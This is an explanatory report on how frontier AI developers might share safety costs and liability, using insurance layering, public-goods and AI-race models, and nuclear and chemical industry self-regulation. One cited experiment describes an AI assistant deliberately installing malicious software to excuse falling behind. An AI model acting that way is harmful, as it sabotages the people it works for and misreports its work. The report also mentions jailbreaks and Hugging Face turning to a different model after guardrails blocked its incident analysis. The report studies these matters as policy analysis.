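# Mutual Assistance and Cost-Sharing Among Frontier AI Developers

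## What can AI developers share, and what counts as mutual assistance?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, are young companies built on AI. Google and Meta are older and have other large businesses. Microsoft and Amazon also train models and rent computing power to others. These companies compete for the same customers, researchers and chips. They also have some reason to help one another, because a serious failure at one can harm the rest.

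Mutual assistance is help that one developer gives another, in money, staff, computing power, tools or information, under an agreement or by custom. Cost-sharing is broader and includes any rule for dividing the cost of safety work or of a loss among several developers, even a rule imposed by a legislature. If a statute made Google pay part of the damages for an accident at Meta, that would be cost-sharing but not really assistance. Renting computing power to a rival at the market price is neither mutual assistance nor cost-sharing.

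### Why one company's failure costs the others

One thing AI developers can share is public trust. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports an experiment in which 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. The assistant either followed procedure or deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment as an excuse for falling behind with its work. People who read about the sabotage thought worse of the assistant and of its whole group, whether chatbots or human assistants. A second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about "AIs, in general" or humans in general. The AI's misconduct still lowered people's opinion of all AIs, but the human's misconduct did not lower their opinion of humanity. These findings suggest that people may not distinguish between AIs as much as the companies would like.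 But participants gave moral ratings after reading invented stories, so the findings don't show that customers would leave Anthropic after an accident at OpenAI.

New regulation could also spread the damage. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) compares AI to nuclear power, whose growth stalled for a generation after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl brought public anger and closer official scrutiny. He argues that a comparable AI accident would hurt every company in the industry, including the careful ones. Trout works at an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in the remedy he recommends. One industry's history is also weak evidence about another's, but regulators do tend to write rules for a whole industry.

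Developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to bypass its safeguards) that works on one company's model may work on another's. A flaw in a single model can also affect the many other businesses that build on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80 percent of deployments. Thousands of an insurer's apparently separate customers could therefore all make a claim in the same week.

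### Prevention, help and compensation

Developers can share the cost of preventing harm, which covers safety research, testing and writing standards. If Anthropic pays for a test that reveals whether a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and publishes it, Meta can run the same test the next day for almost nothing. The test is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, makes the same point about software that detects and constrains dangerous AI behaviour. One company can use the software without leaving less for the others, who can easily copy it once it is released. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay. Economists call this free riding, taking the benefit of a shared effort without contributing to it, and it usually leads the group to spend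 too little.

Help during an incident, by contrast, has to arrive within hours or days. It might consist of engineers, spare computing power, or a warning that the same attacker is about to target another developer. In July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to use AI to analyse the attack. According to Fortune (2026), it first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safety guardrails blocked a large part of the work. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that it then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own machines. Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, but its difficulty shows what useful help might look like. That week it needed a capable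 model that would handle malicious code, not money, and quick permission from a developer to use one would have helped a great deal.

Developers could share the cost of compensating people harmed in an incident. OpenAI faces a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and other harms, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The plaintiffs are seeking compensation from OpenAI, not from Google or Anthropic. If the developers had formed an industry mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures, their rivals' premiums would pay part of any award it covered against OpenAI.

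Any of this can rest on goodwill, a contract or a law, and the difference matters most when helping becomes expensive. A company that helps out of goodwill can stop whenever it likes. A contract binds only those who signed it, and only to its written terms. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' safety body, combines voluntary participation with contractual limits. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that members voluntarily signed an agreement on sharing safety information in March 2025, but that the agreement restricts what recipients may do with the information.

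A legal duty applies even to companies that never agreed to it. According to Trout, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires major AI companies to report their safeguards to the government. This reporting duty does not oblige them to help one another. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, comes closer to cost-sharing. It would make every frontier developer in an AI model's chain of development "jointly and severally" liable for catastrophic harm, so a victim could collect the full sum from any one of them and leave the companies to divide the cost among themselves. The bill is not law, and it would cover only companies that helped develop the model.

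An industry custom can also become something like a duty. In deciding whether a company was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, courts generally treat a breach of industry standards and customs as strong evidence against the company, according to Lawfare. If four developers voluntarily run a safety test, skipping it may therefore count against a fifth.

### Who pays for an accident, and in what order

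A hypothetical case shows how these arrangements would work together. A developer's model disrupts payment systems and hospitals in several countries, and the courts find the developer liable for $60 billion. That sum is large but plausible. Trout puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion, and Friedman cites $125 billion for Hurricane Katrina. The developer has an insurance policy and $21 billion that it can turn into cash. Its rivals have agreed in advance to contribute up to a fixed limit.

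| Who pays | Amount | Running total | Why the payment stops there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, before its insurance begins | $1 billion | $1 billion | The policy starts to pay |
| Its insurer | $4 billion | $5 billion | The policy reaches its limit |
| The developer again, from what it has left | $20 billion | $25 billion | The company is insolvent |
| Rival developers, under their agreement | $15 billion | $40 billion | The agreement reaches its limit |
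| The state | $12 billion | $52 billion | The legislature votes no more |
| The victims | $8 billion | $60 billion | Nobody else is left to pay |

The first $1 billion is the retention, the part of a loss that the insured company bears before an insurer or government pays. Insurers insist on it because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear part of the loss. Once the policy has run out, the developer pays again until it has no money left. It is then judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it has caused. The $12 billion from taxpayers is a government backstop, an explicit or expected public promise to bear losses that companies or insurers cannot or will not bear.

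The order reflects responsibility, not timing. A government would probably send emergency relief within days, years before a court settled the damages.

Some rows of the table are more realistic than others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover in full or in large part, but much less cover is available today. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough even for the lawsuits they already face. Developers also differ enormously in how much they can pay from their own funds, and a judgment that would bankrupt a young company might only reduce Google's profits for a few quarters. The rivals' row is the most speculative. Friedman proposes a statute requiring all other frontier developers to cover what the responsible one cannot. Without the rivals' contribution, the state and the victims would bear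 $35 billion of the loss between them instead of $20 billion.

Trout and colleagues describe American nuclear power's existing scheme for covering accidents, in which insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear companies together pay about $13 billion more, and the government pays last.

The payers near the bottom of the table influence the ones above them long before any accident. Suppose the accident has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, and a precaution costing $150 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent an average of $300 million a year in losses (half a percent of $60 billion), twice its price. But the developer stands to lose only $21 billion, so its own average saving would be $105 million. On money alone, it would skip the precaution. Its insurer has $4 billion at stake, which adds $20 million and brings the total to $125 million,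 still less than the price. The rivals' $15 billion adds another $75 million, so together the companies would save $200 million a year by spending $150 million. The rivals therefore have a reason to press the developer to take the precaution, or even to help pay for it.

Now suppose the government promises in advance to pay everything above $25 billion. The rivals owe nothing, the private saving falls back to $125 million, and the precaution again costs more than it saves for everyone who could take it. Victims gain because they are paid in full if the accident happens, but without the precaution it is twice as likely to happen. A promise that starts at $40 billion would not change the rivals' share or their interest in the developer's conduct. Where a public promise starts therefore matters more here than its size.

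The numbers are made up, and nobody knows the true probabilities. The calculation also leaves out a real developer's fear for its reputation and future profits. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures or on a formal promise. Trout and colleagues argue that a government cannot credibly deny in advance that it would rescue a critical industry or aid the public after a disaster. If the companies expect the money, they may behave as though the government had promised it.

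Friedman points out that a kind of moral hazard exists even without a backstop, because a judgment-proof company can lose no more than its assets and its victims bear the remaining losses. His scheme would move that burden to the other developers, who are better placed than the public to address the problem. He would normally call on them only after the responsible company had exhausted its own money, but he allows for an earlier trigger where a bankruptcy would itself be dangerous, for instance because it would interrupt important safety work. An earlier trigger spares the responsible company some of the cost, which weakens its reason to be careful.

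### Support for financing and support for liability

Government help for AI companies comes in two forms that public debate often runs together. Financing support helps a company raise or repay money. The government might guarantee its loans, so that lenders get paid if the company defaults, or rescue it from insolvency. Liability support concerns the harm a company does to other people. It includes:

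- a cap, which limits the damages the company must pay;
- an indemnity, under which the state pays them in the company's place;
- public reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers and covers part of their losses.

Loan guarantees and liability caps respond to different failures. A developer that builds more data centres than its customers will pay for needs financing, which a liability cap doesn't provide. A loan guarantee doesn't compensate a hospital that an AI system has damaged.

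In November 2025 the two became confused. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a Wall Street Journal event that she expected a federal "backstop" for the company's spending on data centres. The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* makes clear that she meant loan guarantees. A podcast released the same day included Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he expected the government to end up as the insurer of last resort. Gizmodo observed that the average listener could think several OpenAI executives were asking for a guarantee that the company would not fail.

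Altman had been answering a different question. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the US government would come to insure AI companies as it insures nuclear plants. The comparison was loose, because private insurers and the nuclear companies pay before the government does. Cowen thought the government would inevitably become the insurer of last resort and worried about it becoming the insurer of first resort. Altman agreed that he did not want the government writing OpenAI's insurance policies. But he also used past financial crises, when governments rescued failing firms, to illustrate his answer, so listeners were not solely to blame for the confusion.

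The next day he tried to separate the two. He wrote in a post, reported in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025), that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it failed commercially. He still saw a role for the state in catastrophes such as a nation-scale AI cyberattack, according to the technology outlet CIOL. In the same post, ITPro reported, he put OpenAI's spending commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected annualized revenue to reach just over $20 billion by the end of 2025.

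Liability support also takes different forms, which place the cost on different people. In the hypothetical accident, a cap of $5 billion would let the developer keep the $20 billion it could have paid. Victims would lose that money unless someone else paid it. Under an indemnity, taxpayers would pay it. Two proposals would limit developers' liability without lending them money. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a cap, but would require developers to carry insurance and to pay damages for catastrophic accidents even if they had taken every reasonable care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbour, a legal rule that shields a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. It would cover lawsuits over what users do with a model, but the developer would remain liable for harm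 from its own use of the model.

The two forms overlap in one situation, when the $60 billion accident leaves its developer insolvent and the government lends it money to stay open. The loan is financing support, but it may also let the developer pay victims it could not pay if it went bankrupt. The loan's effect on future care depends largely on whether shareholders lose their stake before any public money arrives. If they do, they have as much to fear from an accident as they had before. Otherwise, the government has in effect capped their liability.

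## Why would rival developers pay for one another's safety, and why might they refuse?

Suppose five developers could jointly fund a $100 million safety programme that would cut the industry's expected losses by $300 million. If they all have the same amount at stake, the programme saves each of them $60 million. None would pay for it alone, because that would mean spending $100 million to save $60 million. If all five split the cost equally, each pays $20 million and comes out $40 million ahead. But a developer that lets the other four pay comes out $60 million ahead.

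Refusing only works if enough of the others go ahead anyway:

| Developers that pay | Cost to each payer | Net result for each payer | Net result for each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20 million | $40 million gain | – |
| 4 | $25 million | $35 million gain | $60 million gain |
| 3 | $33 million | $27 million gain | $60 million gain |
| 2 | $50 million | $10 million gain | $60 million gain |
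| 1 | $100 million | $40 million loss | $60 million gain |

Any two of the five developers could profitably fund the programme by themselves. Once only two are left, neither can quit without ending it, so both have a reason to stay. But every developer would rather be one of the three that pay nothing, and the programme could stall for years while they all wait for others to fund it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* adds that a small group of payers would harm itself if it punished the others by refusing to cooperate. If the two cancelled the programme in protest, each would lose its own $10 million.

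A programme that can be any size is harder to fund. Suppose each dollar spent cuts the industry's losses by three dollars, spread equally over the five companies. The developer that spends the dollar gets 60 cents back, so it loses 40 cents whatever its rivals do. A company that cares only about its own profits therefore contributes nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by refusing to cooperate, although all would do better if they all cooperated.

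### When one developer has more to lose

Now suppose one developer bears 40 percent of the industry's losses and the other four bear 15 percent each. The programme would save the first developer $120 million, so it would pay the full $100 million and still gain $20 million. The other four would save $45 million each without paying anything.

The economist Mancur Olson called this a "privileged" group, meaning one in which at least one member gains enough that it would pay the whole cost itself. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) contrasts it with an "intermediate" group, in which nobody would pay alone but the members are few enough to notice who is contributing. The five equal developers are an intermediate group, which Olson thought might or might not get what it wanted. In a very large group, nobody notices one missing contribution, so members need a separate reward or penalty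 that depends on whether they pay, which Olson called a selective incentive. Five developers could use one too, for instance by giving contributors the programme's results six months early.

A privileged group still tends to spend too little. If a second phase of the programme cost another $100 million and cut losses by a further $200 million, the industry as a whole would gain, but the large developer would save only $80 million, so it would stop after the first phase. The cost is also divided unevenly. Olson wrote of a "surprising tendency for the 'exploitation' of the great by the small", and here the four smaller developers gain $180 million between them, while the large one, which pays, gains $20 million.

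It isn't obvious which real company would be the large one. Google has more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it has more to lose from shared liability. But a young company that sells only AI could lose most of its value if the public turned against the technology.

Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, tested Olson's idea with 81 people in Amsterdam, who played in groups of three for ten rounds. Each person received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a common pot. In ordinary groups, each member received half a token for every token in the pot. In privileged groups, one member received one and a half tokens instead, and so made money by contributing everything. The privileged groups contributed an average of 26 of their 60 tokens a round, and the ordinary groups about 13.

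In other sessions, participants could also pay to reduce the earnings of anyone in their group. Average contributions rose to 47 tokens in ordinary groups but only 37 in privileged ones, a gap that could be due to chance. However, the members who had less to gain clearly responded less to punishment when they shared a group with someone who had more to gain, giving about 9 tokens each, against 16 in ordinary groups. If companies behave like this, a dominant developer could get a safety programme started but make it harder to persuade the others to pay a fair share. The participants were individuals playing for an average of about €14, though, whereas companies negotiate through lawyers and can sign contracts.

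### Some safety work needs everyone, and some needs only one success

So far, it hasn't mattered what the $100 million buys, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that it can matter a great deal, because people's efforts combine in different ways. Sometimes they add up, sometimes only the best single effort counts, and sometimes the whole group is only as safe as its weakest member.

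Success in finding jailbreaks depends mostly on total effort, since each extra team is likely to find some flaws that the others missed. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, puts the joint development of standards for safety assessment in the same category. A developer gets back only 60 cents for each dollar it spends on such work.

The benefit from published alignment methods (techniques for making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) depends on the best single effort. Once one developer has published a method that works, four inferior ones add nothing. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that the same might be true of advances in formal verification (the use of mathematical proof to check how a system behaves). Hirshleifer found that this kind of good suffers most from underfunding, since everyone has a reason to wait for somebody else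 to succeed. Pooling the money would help, because five separate $20 million projects might all miss what one $100 million project could find. The large developer from the earlier example would help even more, since Reuben and Riedl note that, in theory, a privileged group largely overcomes the underfunding of this kind of good.

Researchers don't know in advance which method will work, so several independent attempts may be better than one big one.

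Security against theft is closer to the weakest-link case. If the developers' models have similar dangerous capabilities, a thief needs to steal only one. Suppose each of the five developers must spend $20 million of the $100 million on its own security, and the $300 million saving arrives only if all five do. A developer that skips the work saves $20 million but loses its $60 million share of the saving, so it can't free ride. It may still refuse to pay for fear that another company will skip the work and make its own spending worthless. Either everyone paying or nobody paying can therefore be stable, and the developers need evidence of one another's security more than one another's money. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg found that even the best stable outcome is inefficient when each participant knows only its own costs.

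Weakest-link work also gives developers the clearest reason to pay for a rival's safety. If the fifth developer can't afford its $20 million, the other four could give it $5 million each. Each would then spend $25 million in total to save $60 million, leaving it $35 million better off. Without that help, they would gain nothing from their own security spending. But a company that could afford the work might pretend that it can't.

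Laboratory experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) strongly confirmed Hirshleifer's ranking. As predicted, free riding was lowest for weakest-link goods and highest for best-shot goods.

Safety work doesn't always fit into one class. Finding an alignment method is a best-shot problem, but using it is closer to a weakest-link one, because a method doesn't make a model safer if the model's developer ignores it. If the method makes models slower or more expensive to run, a developer may know about it and still not use it, and sharing the cost of the research wouldn't fix that. Security isn't a pure weakest-link problem either, since stealing the most capable model would usually do more damage than stealing the fifth most capable.

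### Reputation, regulation and the chance to retaliate

A rival's accident would damage a developer's reputation if customers blame AIs as a group, as participants did in Manoli and colleagues' experiments. Avoiding that damage accounts for part of each developer's $60 million.

But a developer can also profit from a rival's accident. Suppose a developer expects to make $45 million in profit from customers who would leave its rivals after the accidents that the programme would prevent. The programme is then worth only $15 million to that developer, so it would refuse to pay even an equal $20 million share. Shared reputation should matter most for accidents that frighten people about AI as a whole, and least for those that customers can blame on one company's carelessness. Manoli and colleagues' experiments don't show which effect is larger.

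Fear of regulation is harder to turn into a commercial advantage, because a new law usually binds the careful companies too. The nuclear and chemical industries set up schemes to police themselves after disasters, partly because they feared regulation. The threat works best when legislators are likely to act and companies believe a credible programme of their own would make the new rules milder. If they expect strict rules anyway, or none, they have little reason to pay.

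Developers also have more reason to keep paying if they expect to deal with one another repeatedly. Suppose the programme comes up for renewal every year, and the others will cancel it for good if anyone drops out. A developer that leaves after the other four have committed their money saves $20 million that year but loses $40 million in every later year. Leaving is worthwhile only if the developer cares very little about the future.

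A developer might care very little about the future, however, if it expects one company to win the AI race within a year or two. It may also doubt that the other four companies would cancel the arrangement to punish it, since they could carry on without it and still gain $35 million each. A milder penalty, such as excluding the defector from a separate arrangement for sharing warnings about attacks, might be more believable.

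Sharing costs is easier among only a few companies, because they can watch one another and know whom to blame. Olson cites research by John James in a large bank, where subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. This is only loosely relevant because a bank's committees are not competitors, but a missed payment would be hard to hide among five developers.

### What a race does to the calculation

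In the example, safety work costs a developer only money. In a race, it may also delay the developer, and the company that arrives first may take most of the market. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this problem.

"Racing to the Precipice" models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 it values a rival's success as much as its own, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

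Consider a team that doesn't know anyone's skill, including its own. If it cuts its safety by a tiny amount, it raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, the team might have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/*n* when there are *n* teams, and it has now made its own AI more dangerous. The benefit and the cost balance when

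*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. At that point no team gains by changing its own choice alone, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium.

With five teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With two teams, it is 50 percent. Halving the five teams' enmity lowers the chance to 60 percent, and at an enmity of 0.2 they all choose full safety. These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. The direction of the change is more informative, as it suggests that developers would take more care if they had less to lose from a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. A company may also prefer a rival's success to a disaster for purely selfish reasons. *Safe Transformative AI via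 a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the example of a disaster that threatens the wider economy the company depends on.

The model's most surprising result is that knowing more about teams' skill can raise the risk of disaster. With five teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give a 60 percent chance of disaster when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. The chance is 72 percent when each team knows only its own skill, and 67 percent when all teams know one another's skill as well. A team that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. This is a reason for caution about revealing capabilities, but not about sharing safety methods.

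This model does not include a $100 million programme. A team can make itself safer only by slowing down, and it cannot make a rival safer. The model is therefore more useful for explaining why developers cut corners than for predicting whether they would fund research together. Assumptions about who bears the risk also matter. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in which safe development is slower and more expensive, but only the player that behaves unsafely bears the risk. If that were true of real companies, rivals would have little reason to pay for one another's precautions.

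*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that people may overestimate the rewards of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If so, racing may not be in a competitor's own interest.

Armstrong and colleagues also let each team choose only once, whereas real developers release new models repeatedly and can respond to their rivals. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and other AI leaders, including Sam Altman, voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether profit-seeking companies could slow down in this way without government intervention.

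In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Whenever the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In the model, the companies race when this risk is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

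The risk may have to be very high before rivals hold back. In the simplest version of the model, two evenly matched companies do better by holding back together only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the extra yearly profit growth from racing. If profits would grow by 30 percent a year with racing and 20 percent with restraint, the risk would have to exceed roughly 10 percent a year. But the companies in the model care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that concern for the harm to everyone else would make restraint easier.

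In the same model, faster progress in safety favours restraint, because the companies don't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. The rate of safety progress is fixed in the model, but a joint research programme might increase it. That could both reduce the risk directly and shorten the delay that restraint requires. It would not guarantee restraint, since racing can still be a stable outcome in the model even when safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

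*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that if a disaster would hurt a company equally whoever caused it, the fear of disaster doesn't affect the company's decision about whether to move before its rival. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is largely about whether holding back makes a disaster less likely. Holding back reduces the risk if the rival slows down too, but hardly at all if the rival will build the same system a month later. Paying for safety research avoids much of this difficulty, because a good method can reduce the risk whoever builds the system first.

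### Secrets, useful discoveries and outsiders

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing also promotes secrecy and makes cooperation on safety research much harder, although its main concern is the rivalry between the United States and China. Fudenberg and Koh show how secrecy can make a company more tempted to break an agreement to slow down. If it can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

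This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more information generally makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in their model can't respond to one another. When companies can respond, seeing a rival's progress may reassure them that the rival isn't pulling ahead. Real developers can see and respond to each other's progress only in part, because they often use models internally before the public sees them.

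Another difficulty is that safety research can make models more useful. Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be separated from improvements in capability, including testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. They think this is much harder for alignment research, work on making systems more reliable and methods of supervising advanced AI. The developer in the earlier example would gain $20 million by funding the whole programme alone and publishing the results. If the results also helped rivals build better products, and this cost the developer $30 million in profit, it would lose $10 million overall and would refuse. It would be more willing to share an emergency procedure than a discovery that makes its model better at long tasks.

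Rivals outside the group create different problems for different kinds of work. If five developers share the cost of an alignment method and publish it, a sixth can use it without paying. The five still save just as much, though they may resent it. But a sixth developer with poor security and an equally dangerous model can undo the benefit of the others' spending on theft prevention. A company that released a dangerous model for anyone to download would undo it even faster.

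More rivals can also increase the pressure to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing an industry among more companies shifts its fixed resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams usually increase the danger, but can reduce it when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

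### Experiments on cooperation in a race

There is little direct evidence about how AI developers behave when they could share the cost of safety. The closest experiments put ordinary people or AI models into simplified races.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and asked them to choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it also increased their own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

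The researchers found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent versions, although they had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was players' response to their opponents. Judging by the coefficients in the most detailed analyses, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

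The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The patterns fit the idea that carelessness spreads between competitors, and that one developer's restraint might encourage another's. But the experiment left out the main reason for mutual assistance, because a player lost nothing when the opponent had a setback. Players also had no way to pay to make each other safer.

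*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had leading language models play the same game and extended it to more than two companies. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than people's. This result may matter if companies start to rely on AI for strategic advice, but it is weak evidence about how their executives would divide a $100 million bill.

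## When have rivals in other industries helped and policed one another?

Companies in other dangerous industries have already had to decide, with their own money at stake, whether to help and police one another. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and chemical manufacturers promised to follow common safety codes, mainly to prevent harm. To prepare for the aftermath of an accident or outage, electric utilities lend one another repair crews, and oil companies share equipment for closing a well that blows out on the seabed.

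### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, knowing that an accident at any one plant could hurt them all. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the first in-depth account of what followed, presents it as a surprising success for self-regulation.

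The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes how it works in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, including every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Its budget is about $110 million a year, close to the cost of the hypothetical safety programme that five AI developers might share. Most of the money comes from dues based on how many sites and reactors each member has, so large operators pay more, but small ones must still pay a share.

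Member companies also lend INPO staff. INPO has about 305 permanent employees and borrows others for 18 to 24 months at a time. It expected to borrow about 650 more for short assignments in 2025. These people help inspect other companies' plants and take what they learn back to their own companies.

INPO inspects its members about every two years. In a full review, 18 to 25 experts examine operations, maintenance, training and other areas, and watch control-room staff handle simulated emergencies. Smaller teams visit between full reviews, and their size depends on how well the plant is doing. INPO gives each plant a score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the company's chief executive. It judges plants against standards that often go beyond federal rules.

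A weak plant gets help as well as criticism. If it has trouble with part of its maintenance, INPO may send someone from another company who does that job particularly well. INPO gives weaker plants priority, which makes sense if the industry is only as safe as its weakest member. INPO executive Jeff Place said in a January 2026 interview that just under 70 percent of plants were doing well enough to need only the lightest level of attention (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*).

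INPO also spreads lessons from accidents and near misses. For the most urgent events, members must share a preliminary report within six working days. INPO analyses the reports and sends recommendations to the industry, and members must follow some of them.

Much of INPO's power comes from chief executives not wanting to look bad in front of one another. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the executives meet several times a year and have to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's nuclear plant but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units.

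Poor evaluations also make insurance more expensive, because INPO shares its evaluations with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an industry mutual. NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO, as Trout notes, so a company that left INPO could put its insurance at risk.

If a company still doesn't respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership. Trout cites a case from Rees's book in which INPO showed the NRC and a company's board the warnings that the company had ignored. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice revealed its assessments to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

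These disclosures are exceptions. INPO normally keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will speak frankly, and it expects members not to use them for competitive advantage. But if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules, it must make sure someone tells the NRC.

*Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure. That complaint makes it harder to attribute INPO's influence to a consistently strict regulator. Still, the NRC can close a plant, and a company that has ignored INPO's warnings has reason to fear a shutdown.

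It is hard to establish how much safer INPO has made nuclear power. INPO reports that the typical American plant is available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and workplace accidents are close to record lows. But these figures are INPO's own, and the NRC was supervising the same plants throughout. There are also no non-members to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that this problem is common in concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins a self-regulation program at the same time.

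INPO's descriptions of its progress also vary. It aims to halve the number of "consequential events", its term for likely precursors of more serious ones, by 2030. In its January 2025 account for the NRC, it called this goal challenging. A year later, Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both may be true, but outsiders can't easily check either without the plant-level results, which INPO keeps private.

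### Chemical companies police themselves without penalties

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of their country's chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

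Chemical companies had a shared reputation to repair, and their main trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Jennifer Nash compared trade associations' environmental codes and observed that they appeared only in industries that the public or government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

The association required every member to join the programme. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, covering pollution, worker safety, emergencies and dealings with customers and neighbours. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't specify how much pollution to cut. Each company set its own targets and managed its own improvements. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices.

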